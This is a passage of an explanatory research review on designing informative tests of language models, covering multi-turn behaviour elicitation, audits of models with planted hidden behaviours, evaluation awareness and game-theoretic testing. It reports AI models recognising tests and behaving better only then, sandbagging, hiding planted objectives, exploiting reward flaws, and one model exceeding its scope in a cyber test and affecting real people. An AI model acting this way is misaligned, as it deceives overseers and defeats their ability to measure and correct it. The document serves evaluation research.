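Some methods approximate a full plan with less computation. *BINOCULARS for Efficient, Nonmyopic Sequential Experimental Design* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2019) describes a method that chooses a whole batch of experiments as if no results would arrive in between, runs one of them, and then repeats the process. This clearly outperformed one-step selection in two numerical tasks, finding the maximum of an unknown function and estimating its integral. In the two-turn example, a version that keeps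 the turns in order would find the setup turn, because the best pair is "setup, then question".

Another approach is to train a model to choose informative questions itself. *Amortising Bayesian Experimental Design for Sequential Information Gathering in LLMs* (Hartmann, Harvey and colleagues, 2026) rewarded a model for the expected information gain of its next question and for naming the target within three turns. The training more than doubled a 7-billion-parameter model's success rate at 20 Questions, but raised a 14-billion-parameter model's rate by only 4.2 percentage points for animals and 1.8 for plants. The trained models ran at least 25 times faster than BED-LLM.

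BED-LLM did better than simply asking in every setting that Choudhury and colleagues tried. In Hartmann and colleagues' reimplementation, it did worse than simply asking when the 14-billion-parameter model had to identify animals, so its advantage may depend on the model or on implementation details. Hartmann and colleagues did not vary the three-turn horizon, so their results do not show whether looking further ahead helped.

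### Searching for a behaviour over several turns

Studies that try to provoke a particular behaviour come closer to testing a model's hidden tendencies. In *Eliciting Behaviors in Multi-Turn Conversations*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained a small model by reinforcement learning to write the user's side of a conversation. In one task, the target model has already answered a question correctly, and the user tries to make it say it was wrong. In another, the user has stated a preference, such as a dietary restriction, and tries to make the target violate it later. The table gives the average success rate over five target models.

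| User's messages | Correct answer retracted | Preference violated |
|---|---|---|
| Existing benchmark | 4.4% | 25.0% |
| Untrained model with instructions | 1.9% | 7.7% |
| One trained message | 41.8% | 14.6% |
| Two trained messages | 38.7% | 19.3% |

Huang and colleagues report an average of 45% for the first task, using the better of the two trained methods for each target. Two messages beat one on three of the five targets in the first task and on all five in the second. But the second task had only 20 test cases, and on three of the five targets the existing benchmark beat both trained methods.

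On one target in the first task, Huang and colleagues also tried three messages. Both the success rate and the number of successes per query fell as the number of messages rose from one to three. A user who can send more messages should be able to do at least as well by starting with the best single message, so the decline probably reflects the difficulty of learning a longer plan. Huang and colleagues suggest that it is hard to determine during training which message led to a success, and that the model is initially biased towards direct approaches over indirect ones.

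The trained users also tended to settle on one approach. In the first task, accusing the target of having just given a wrong answer succeeded 51.6% of the time. Much of the benefit therefore came from finding a good script rather than from reacting to replies.

A message that made every model retract every correct answer would succeed 100% of the time but provide no information about how the models differ. To measure how readily a model retracts correct answers, a tester would want messages that succeed about half the time, and Huang and colleagues' method does not search for those.

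### Audits of planted behaviours

Researchers can check a method against a known answer by training a model to hide a specific behaviour. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 such models from Llama 3.3 70B in *AuditBench*. Each has one of 14 planted behaviours, such as favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, and most of the models rarely disclose it when asked. An investigator language model questions the target until it has written 25,000 tokens, then makes ten guesses. A run succeeds if any guess is right.

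The investigator succeeded in 35.5% of runs with ordinary multi-turn chat. Letting it use unusual prompting techniques, such as writing the start of the target's reply, made no difference (34.5% to 35.0%). But when a second model wrote a varied batch of prompts for the same techniques, the success rate rose to between 51.6% and 58.0%.

This comparison doesn't cleanly show that broad batches are better than step-by-step questioning, because the batches came with extra computation and investigators without them often neglected their tools. In two-thirds of the runs that offered raw text completion, the investigator never used it. The gains also came mostly from models trained on documents describing their behaviour. For the hardest group of models, which were trained on example conversations and then given the strongest training against confessing, no tool raised success by more than 2.1 percentage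 points.

Some planted behaviours, such as deferring to users who are wrong, need several turns to appear. The investigator found this one in 17 of 64 runs with ordinary chat, and in 41 of 64 when it could also read multi-turn conversations between the target and Petri, a separate auditing program. But these transcripts distracted it from other behaviours. It found a strong concern for animal welfare in only 37 of 64 runs with them, down from 60 without them.

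Another planted behaviour shows why planning may not be the main difficulty. The model gives only positive feedback to people who work at Anthropic and behaves normally with everyone else. An investigator could expose this by claiming to work there and then asking for criticism of a weak essay. With ordinary chat, the investigator rarely found the behaviour because it had no reason to try that claim. When a tool made the target write the user's messages, the target produced users who said they worked at Anthropic, and the investigator succeeded in 29 of 32 runs. A dynamic programme can only order the prompts it is given, so it would not help if none of them included this claim.

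Investigators sometimes guessed wrong even with good evidence. Petri's summaries of one model described the planted behaviour, enthusiasm that grew over a conversation, but investigators mistook it for flattery. Sheshadri and colleagues conclude that checking a hypothesis is easier than thinking of the right one. Fisher information applies only after someone has defined θ, so it cannot help investigators come up with the hypothesis.

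Human auditors have had some success with such problems. Sheshadri and colleagues report that in an earlier exercise by Marks and colleagues (2025), three of four teams found a model's hidden objective, which was to exploit flaws in its reward. *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025) describes models that hide a keyword, an instruction or the user's gender, and reports that many techniques substantially improved an auditor's chances of uncovering the secret. None of these audits compared a planned sequence of questions with one chosen a step at a time.

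### Environments that reveal a goal

A tester studying an agent may choose a situation instead of a question. Inverse reinforcement learning is a method for inferring an agent's goals from its actions, and in the active version the tester also chooses where to observe the agent. *Toward Information Theoretic Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Bajgar, Gould and colleagues, 2024) tests the active version with a simulated expert moving around a small grid. The tester knows the map but not the penalties for stepping on mud, water or lava. Each penalty could be anything from 0 to 100 points.

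The response law is the assumption that the expert takes action a in state s with probability proportional to e^(βQ(s,a)), where Q is the total reward the expert can expect after that action and β is how reliably it picks the best action. For each possible starting square, Bajgar and colleagues simulated the expert's path under many candidate penalties and calculated the expected information gain. They then started the expert at the square with the highest expected gain, updated their belief and repeated the process.

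This left less uncertainty about the rewards than random starting squares did. An earlier method starts the expert where its actions are least predictable. The grid contains a "jail" square that the expert can never leave, where every action is equally good and the expert therefore acts at random. The method started the expert in the jail every time and gave no information about the penalties. The heavy-metal question has the same problem, because its answer is hard to predict but gives no information about the target.

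Bajgar and colleagues also compared whole paths with single actions. A path revealed more than one action but less than the same number of separately chosen single actions (paths averaged 8.8 steps). On the grid with mud, water and lava, a single action revealed nearly as much as a whole path, because a few squares held nearly all the information. If a tester can place an agent in any situation with no effort, choosing each situation separately may therefore be better than letting one run continue. Longer runs become more attractive if setting up each situation takes a lot of work.

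Each starting square was the best single choice at the time, so this study does not test planning either. Applying the method to a language-model agent would remove one unknown, because a tester who builds the environment knows how it responds to each action. But the tester would still have to assume that the agent acts almost optimally towards a stable goal. An agent that lacks the skill to finish a task could be mistaken for one whose goal does not include finishing it.

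## Models that recognise the test or adapt to it

The simulated expert on the grid moves the same way whether or not anyone is studying it, but a language model may behave differently when it is being tested. If it can distinguish tests from ordinary use, its answers may show only how it behaves in tests. If it can predict the tester's plan, changing the plan may change its answers. These two cases lead to different mathematical problems.

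| What the response depends on | Kind of problem | What the tester needs |
|---|---|---|
| The inputs and the hidden state, by a fixed law | POMDP | The law, apart from θ |
| Also whether the model takes the input for a test | POMDP with recognition as a hidden state | Data that separate recognition from θ |
| Also the tester's rule for choosing inputs | Game | Assumptions about what the model wants, knows and can do |

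A model that predicts the tester's plan from the questions still follows a fixed law, because the same questions lead to the same predictions. The law depends on the plan only if information about the plan reaches the model some other way, for example if the tester publishes the method before the model is trained, or if the developer keeps training the model until it passes.

In a POMDP, the probability of an answer is p(y | h, u, θ). In a game, it also depends on the tester's policy π, so it becomes p(y | h, u, θ, π). The scores still sum for any fixed policy, so the tester can calculate the information that policy yields. But the backward recursion no longer finds the best policy, because it chooses the last input while holding the response law fixed. In a game, changing the rule for the last input could change the answers to all the earlier ones.

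### A game against a fixed opponent

Thorbergsson and Hooker simulate a game that resembles a strategic contest. The experimenter and an opponent each choose left or right at the same time and earn points. The opponent switches between choosing at random and always choosing right. Each cell of the payoff table lists the experimenter's points first.

| | Opponent plays left | Opponent plays right |
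|---|---|---|
| Experimenter plays left | 2, 0 | 0, 1 |
| Experimenter plays right | 1, 2 | 1, 1 |

Let s be 1 if the opponent's last strategy was random play and −1 if it was always playing right. Let u be 1 for the experimenter's last play if it was right and −1 if it was left, and let u′ be the same for the play before. The opponent uses random play next with probability 1/(1 + e^−x), where

x = 1.2u + u′ + θs

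The unknown θ, 0.7 in the simulation, measures how strongly the opponent sticks to a strategy.

If the experimenter could see the strategies, each play would provide p(1−p) of information about θ, where p is the probability of random play. After two plays of right, p is 0.95 or 0.82, depending on the opponent's last strategy, and the information is 0.05 or 0.15. After one play of left and one of right, the information is between 0.21 and 0.24. The FOFI policy therefore tries to alternate between left and right.

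Thorbergsson and Hooker made the experimenter follow the planned play with probability 0.8 and do the opposite otherwise, because a real opponent can often counter predictable play. The table gives the root-mean-square errors and adds FOFI and POFI with m = 0 to the earlier comparison.

| Policy | Root-mean-square error |
|---|---|
| Random play | 0.2668 |
| FOFI | 0.2676 |
| POFI, m = 0 | 0.2718 |
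| POFI, m = 1 | 0.2711 |
| POFI, m = 2 | 0.2567 |
| POFI, m = 3 | 0.2500 |

Alternating gained nothing over random play, probably because the experimenter sees only the opponent's plays, and a play of right fits both strategies. (The paper's description of the m = 1 policy prescribes the same play in every situation, apparently a misprint.)

The simulated opponent reacts to the experimenter's last two plays by the same formula, whichever policy the experimenter uses. The game is therefore an ordinary partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), and making the plays partly random can only reduce the information. The results don't show how well the method would work against an opponent who adapts to the policy.

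Suppose such an opponent has worked out that the experimenter tries to alternate. After playing left, the experimenter is 80% likely to play right next, so under the points table the opponent earns an average of 1.6 points by playing left and 1 by playing right. After the experimenter plays right, the opponent's best reply is to play right, which earns 1 point. This opponent averages 1.3 points per play, compared with 1 under either of the original strategies. Its plays depend only on the experimenter's last play, so they carry no information about θ.

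If the experimenter alternated without any randomness, the opponent could earn 1.5. Only even odds on every play prevent exploitation, because every strategy then earns 1 on average. This is the random play in the first row of the table, so an experimenter who wanted to be impossible to exploit would have to give up the small improvement that planning achieved with m = 3.

### A model that behaves well in tests

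A model that recognises tests can spoil an estimate even when it and the tester are not competing strategically. In a hypothetical example, a model invents a source in 30% of ordinary conversations on some topic, so θ = 0.3, but never does so when it recognises a test. If it recognises 90% of test inputs, the tester sees invented sources in only 0.1 × 0.3 = 3% of trials.

Let r be the recognition rate and q = (1−r)θ the rate in the test. If the tester knows r, the information about θ in one trial is

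(1−r)²/(q(1−q)) = 0.01/(0.03 × 0.97) = 0.34

Without recognition, the Fisher information per trial would be 1/(0.3 × 0.7) = 4.76, about 14 times as much as with recognition. Even with recognition, a thousand trials would give a usable result. The tester divides the observed rate by 0.1 and gets an estimate of about 0.30 with a standard error of 0.054.

An analyst who ignores recognition treats the 3% as an estimate of θ, calculates the information per trial as 1/(0.03 × 0.97) = 34.4 and reports 0.03 ± 0.005. That information figure is 100 times too high, and the estimate is 50 reported standard errors below the true value. The analyst could not detect either error from the data, because 0.03 ± 0.005 correctly describes how often the model invents sources in this test.

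If r is also unknown, the information matrix for θ and r is 1/0.0291 times the matrix with rows (0.01, −0.03) and (−0.03, 0.09). Its determinant is zero, so, as with ability and readiness to comply, the data determine only a combination of the two, (1−r)θ. A limit on r helps a little. If the tester knows only that the model recognises at most 90% of the inputs, θ must lie between 0.03 and 0.30. With more trials, the tester can locate the ends of that range more precisely but cannot bring them closer together.

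The best remedy would be to see on every trial whether the model had recognised the test, and discard the trials where it had. The remaining 10% would provide information of 0.1 × 4.76 = 0.476 per original trial, more than the tester gets from knowing r alone.

An imperfect sign of recognition gives much less information. Suppose a readout flags 65% of the trials in which the model recognises the test and 35% of the others, and the tester knows both percentages. The matrix now has an inverse, but the information about θ, allowing for the unknown r, is only 0.041 per trial. After 1,000 trials the standard error is about 0.16, and matching the precision of the perfect sign would take more than 11 times as many trials. If the tester doesn't know the readout's two error rates, there are four unknowns but only three independent frequencies, so θ is again unidentifiable.

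The model's own remarks have the same problem. Suppose it voices suspicion in 45% of trials and invents a source in 3%. Two explanations predict the same transcripts. The model may always voice its suspicions, in which case r = 0.45 and θ = 0.03/0.55 ≈ 0.055, or it may voice half of them, in which case r = 0.9 and θ = 0.03/0.1 = 0.3.

### Voiced suspicion, detection and changed behaviour

Several kinds of measurement provide evidence about test recognition, but few supply the r in this example. O'Brien, in *Evaluation Awareness*, separates detecting a test from strategically adjusting the answers. A model might adjust by deliberately underperforming on a test of ability, which is known as sandbagging, or by behaving better than it otherwise would. Voicing a suspicion is a third behaviour, since a model may detect a test without mentioning it.

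The early evidence mostly concerned models remarking on tests or detecting them. In 2024, Claude 3 Opus spontaneously reasoned about being in a test during an information-retrieval task. Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues (2025) describe this case in *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models*, along with a later finding that Claude Sonnet 3.7 could recognise alignment evaluations and often understood their precise purpose.

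*Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham et al., 2025) tested how well models could sort transcripts into evaluations and real use. The best model reached an AUC of 0.83, compared with 0.92 for people. Those models are now well out of date, and *EvalDetectBench* (2026) is a newer benchmark for frontier models.

A model that can tell evaluation transcripts from deployment transcripts when asked may not do so unprompted. Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) therefore analyse both the ability and the propensity in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*. They placed four models in simulated scenarios as research assistants at an AI company, mainly to see whether the models would sabotage safety research.

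The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, examined Claude Mythos 5.2 before its release. In 96% of runs, the model considered whether it was being evaluated, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a news report on AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026).

A tester cannot simply set r = 0.96, because a model can consider the possibility that it is being tested without concluding that it is. The 96% figure also covers only tests. If the model raised the possibility just as often in ordinary conversations, it would be unable to tell the two apart. Any extra caution it showed when suspicious would then appear in ordinary use as well, and the test would give roughly the right answer.

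Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* that, in Anthropic's own tests, Mythos 5.2 also voiced more suspicion of being tested than other recent Claude models did. Anthropic thinks this makes the model's behaviour in real use harder to predict.

Models probably recognise tests more often than their output shows. In June 2026, Anthropic described the rates of test recognition in an earlier model, Claude Mythos 5, as significant "and not always verbalized". Linear readouts of a model's activations can help detect unspoken recognition. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), such readouts separated evaluation prompts from deployment prompts in all six models tested, with an AUC above 0.7 at the best layer. If the readout's values are normally distributed with equal spread in both groups, an AUC of 0.7 corresponds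 to about 65% correct classification, the accuracy assumed in the example above.

But those readouts learned to predict where a prompt came from, not whether the model had recognised it as a test. Evaluation prompts may differ from real ones in length, format or topic, and activations reflect these differences whether or not the model has recognised a test. The tester therefore cannot get the error rates they need from a readout's accuracy at sorting prompts. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) argues from experiments on open models that the various measures should not be treated as measuring the same thing.

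Anthropic's November 2026 system card for Mythos 5.2 tries to connect recognition with behaviour. An investigator with interpretability tools reviewed each transcript from an automated audit, and a judge model scored it from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means the internal evidence links a concrete choice the model made to its treating the situation as a test.

*Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that, by this measure, recognition shaped a choice in 43% of the Mythos 5.2 transcripts, 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) describes the publicly available Fable 5.2 as the same underlying model as Mythos 5.2 with stronger safeguards, so the result is probably relevant to ordinary users too.

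Of these figures, the 43% comes closest to measuring changed behaviour, but cheema objects that it gives neither the direction nor the size of the change. A model that adds a polite note about the artificial setting could receive the same score as one that refrains from deleting a file. Adding the note would hardly affect an estimate of θ, while leaving the file alone could account for the whole difference between 0.03 and 0.30. The percentage also depends on the judge's view of what caused a choice, which is harder to check than the choice itself.

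### Changing recognition by experiment

To measure how recognising a test affects a model's behaviour, researchers need to change that recognition and nothing else. One method is steering, which strengthens or weakens a chosen pattern in the model's activations. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview reports that the model's behaviour became slightly worse when researchers weakened its internal representation of being in a test. The same intervention later increased deception more in Claude Opus 4.7 than in earlier models.

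These results are evidence that recognition was improving the models' behaviour in tests. They don't give θ, because weakening a representation may not remove it. Suppose steering raises the rate of invented sources from 3% to 12%. If steering affected only recognition, θ is at least 0.12, but it could still be 0.30 if the model recognised 60% of the tests even with steering. Steering could also have damaged the model's general judgement, in which case θ could be below 0.12. Steering in random directions at the same strength would help check for this.

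Another method is to remove the cues. A tester could give the same task in two forms, one with obvious signs of a test and one closer to ordinary use, and assign trials to the forms at random. A 90% chance of detecting a difference between rates of 3% and 6% at the 5% significance level requires about 1,000 trials of each form. The comparison measures only the effect of the cues that the tester changed, because any unnoticed cues would remain in both forms.

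Without such an experiment, a better test result can have two incompatible explanations. In a cybersecurity test by AISI, Claude Mythos 5 had to retrieve protected data from a simulated network, with internet access deliberately switched on. The model went beyond the intended scope and affected real people and organisations in 9 of 43 runs (21%, with a standard error of about 6 points), according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

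XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that newer models behaved better, but that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether improved training or test recognition was responsible. More runs of the same test would not settle this, because both explanations can produce the same rate of misconduct. A hypothetical fall from 20% to 5% could mean either that θ fell from 0.20 to 0.05 in models that never recognise the test, or that θ stayed at 0.20 and recognition rose from zero to 75%. Companies and governments would want to know which, since in the second case the newer model would be as dangerous in use as its predecessor.

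### Do informative inputs look like tests?

Choosing inputs for their Fisher information might make models more likely to recognise a test, though this is a conjecture. Models might notice because optimised inputs can be very unlike ordinary use. For example, the border inputs that best reveal a changed model are random and usually a single token long, and an adaptive benchmark test consists of a long run of questions at nearly the same difficulty. A scenario designed to tempt a model half the time may also look too convenient to be real.

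Some informative prompts are fairly ordinary, though. One behaviour planted in the earlier audits, praising only Anthropic's staff, appeared when the user claimed to work there and asked for comments on an essay. A tester could check the conjecture by asking models to sort prompts into tests and real use. Some of the test prompts would be chosen for how informative they are and the rest at random from the same topics.

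If the conjecture is true, leaving recognition out of the response law could reverse the ranking of prompts. In a constructed example, a tester uses the logistic curve from benchmark tests. When the model doesn't recognise a test, prompt A reveals the behaviour 50% of the time and prompt B 10% of the time. Their apparent information about θ is 0.25 and 0.09, so the tester chooses A. But the model recognises A as a test 90% of the time and B only 20% of the time, and it never shows the behaviour when it recognises a test. With these rates included, A provides 0.013 and B provides 0.070, more than five times as much.

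Suspicion may also build up during a conversation. It is then a hidden state that the inputs affect, so planning ahead becomes useful. Suppose a blunt question provides 1 unit of information but makes the model suspicious with probability 0.9, while a subtle question provides 0.4 units and makes it suspicious with probability 0.1. Once suspicious, the model stays suspicious and its answers provide no information. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose also that a readout shows the tester when the model has become suspicious.

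With ten questions to ask, one-step selection starts with a blunt question, and the expected total is about 1.1 units. Backward recursion gives a better plan: ask nine subtle questions and then a blunt one, for an expected total of 2.8 units. As with the earlier setup turn, the plan is unnecessary if restarting is easy. Ten fresh conversations with one blunt question each would yield 10 units, unless the model retains memory of earlier conversations and stays suspicious.

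### When every model can give the same answers

The response law can no longer be taken as given if it changes with the tester's policy. Kovarik and colleagues (2025), in *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour*, argue that testers should allow for this possibility. One cautious approach is worst-case design. Let γ be a complete plan for how models with each value of θ would answer. The tester looks for the policy with the highest guaranteed information:

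max over π of min over γ of I(θ; π, γ)

Suppose models with every value of θ can follow the same answering rule without penalty. Under one possible γ, they all do. Then, for any policy, the probability of each record is the same for every θ. Its derivative with respect to θ is therefore zero, which makes the score and the Fisher information zero too. Since Fisher information cannot be negative, the guaranteed amount is exactly zero.

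Making the test longer, more adaptive or less predictable does not change this. Expected information gain does not help either, because no record would change the tester's belief about θ. To get a guarantee above zero, the tester has to assume that some models cannot or would not give the common answers.

One such assumption is that a model cannot prepare for everything. In a constructed example, a model with θ = 0.3 can suppress a behaviour on either of two prompts but not both, and it can base that choice on the tester's policy. If the tester always uses the first prompt, the model suppresses the behaviour there and the trials give no information about θ. If the tester chooses each prompt with equal probability, half the trials on average use the unprepared prompt, which guarantees an expected 4.76/2 = 2.38 units of Fisher information per trial. Any other odds guarantee less, because the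 model would prepare for the more common prompt. Thorbergsson and Hooker could not demonstrate this advantage of randomising because their opponent was fixed.

A stronger assumption is that the model cannot distinguish test inputs from real ones. It must then respond to both in the same way, so it can pass the test only by behaving well in ordinary use. Replaying real requests comes closest to meeting this assumption. Replay is harder for agents, because their tasks involve working accounts and other people. The replayed requests may also include few that could trigger rare, serious misbehaviour.

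In a test of ability, a strong model can imitate a weak one perfectly by failing problems on purpose, so the guaranteed information is still zero. A weak model cannot solve problems beyond its ability, so a success is trustworthy evidence of ability if the answers are hard to guess. But a tester who wants assurance that a model lacks a dangerous skill has to rely on failures, which a strong model can fake.

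### What the model stands to gain

Worst-case design treats the model as if it would do whatever leaves the tester most ignorant. A leader–follower game instead gives the model its own goals. The tester, as leader, commits to a policy, anticipating that the model will respond in the way that best serves those goals.

For example, suppose a deceptive model gains 10 points by passing a test, because passing leads to deployment, and loses 1 point for each task on which it holds back. An honest model has nothing to hold back. In a test of 5 tasks, the deceptive model loses only 5 points by holding back throughout, so it does, and the two models give identical answers. In a test of 12 tasks, it would lose 12 points, more than it gains by passing, so it doesn't hold back and the test separates the two models.

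The longer test works because a model would lose more by pretending than it would gain by passing, not because more tasks average out noise. But if passing were worth 20 points, the 12-task test would reveal nothing. The result depends entirely on values that nobody has measured for a language model, and it is unclear whether a model loses anything by holding back. The leader–follower design can therefore give strong guarantees based on guessed values. Worst-case design avoids these assumptions but often guarantees nothing.

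Interactive POMDPs, which Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi introduced in *A Framework for Sequential Planning in Multi-Agent Settings* (2005), also extend the framework by adding to each player's hidden state a model of the other player, including that player's beliefs. The tester then plans with a belief about what the AI model believes about the tester, and so on. In practice, this chain has to stop at some lowest level, where a player follows a fixed law, as Thorbergsson and Hooker's opponent does.

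A plan made for an opponent at one level can fail against an opponent at another. An experimenter who uses FOFI to plan against the fixed opponent ends up alternating. An opponent one level higher anticipates the alternation, earns its 1.3 points and reveals nothing about θ. An experimenter one level above that opponent would expect this and plan differently, but that plan would be wrong for the fixed opponent. The experimenter can spread the belief over several levels, but this requires a much larger state and a prior that is hard to justify.

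A tester who holds a model's weights can run copies of the model under many policies and record how its answers change, whereas players in an ordinary game have to deduce each other's responses from assumed goals. *Game Theory with Simulation in the Presence of Unpredictable Randomisation* (2024) studies games in which one player can simulate another. If the weights are frozen, these runs could show directly whether telling the model about the test plan changes its behaviour. But every simulated run is also a test, so a model that recognises simulations could behave differently in all of them than it would elsewhere.
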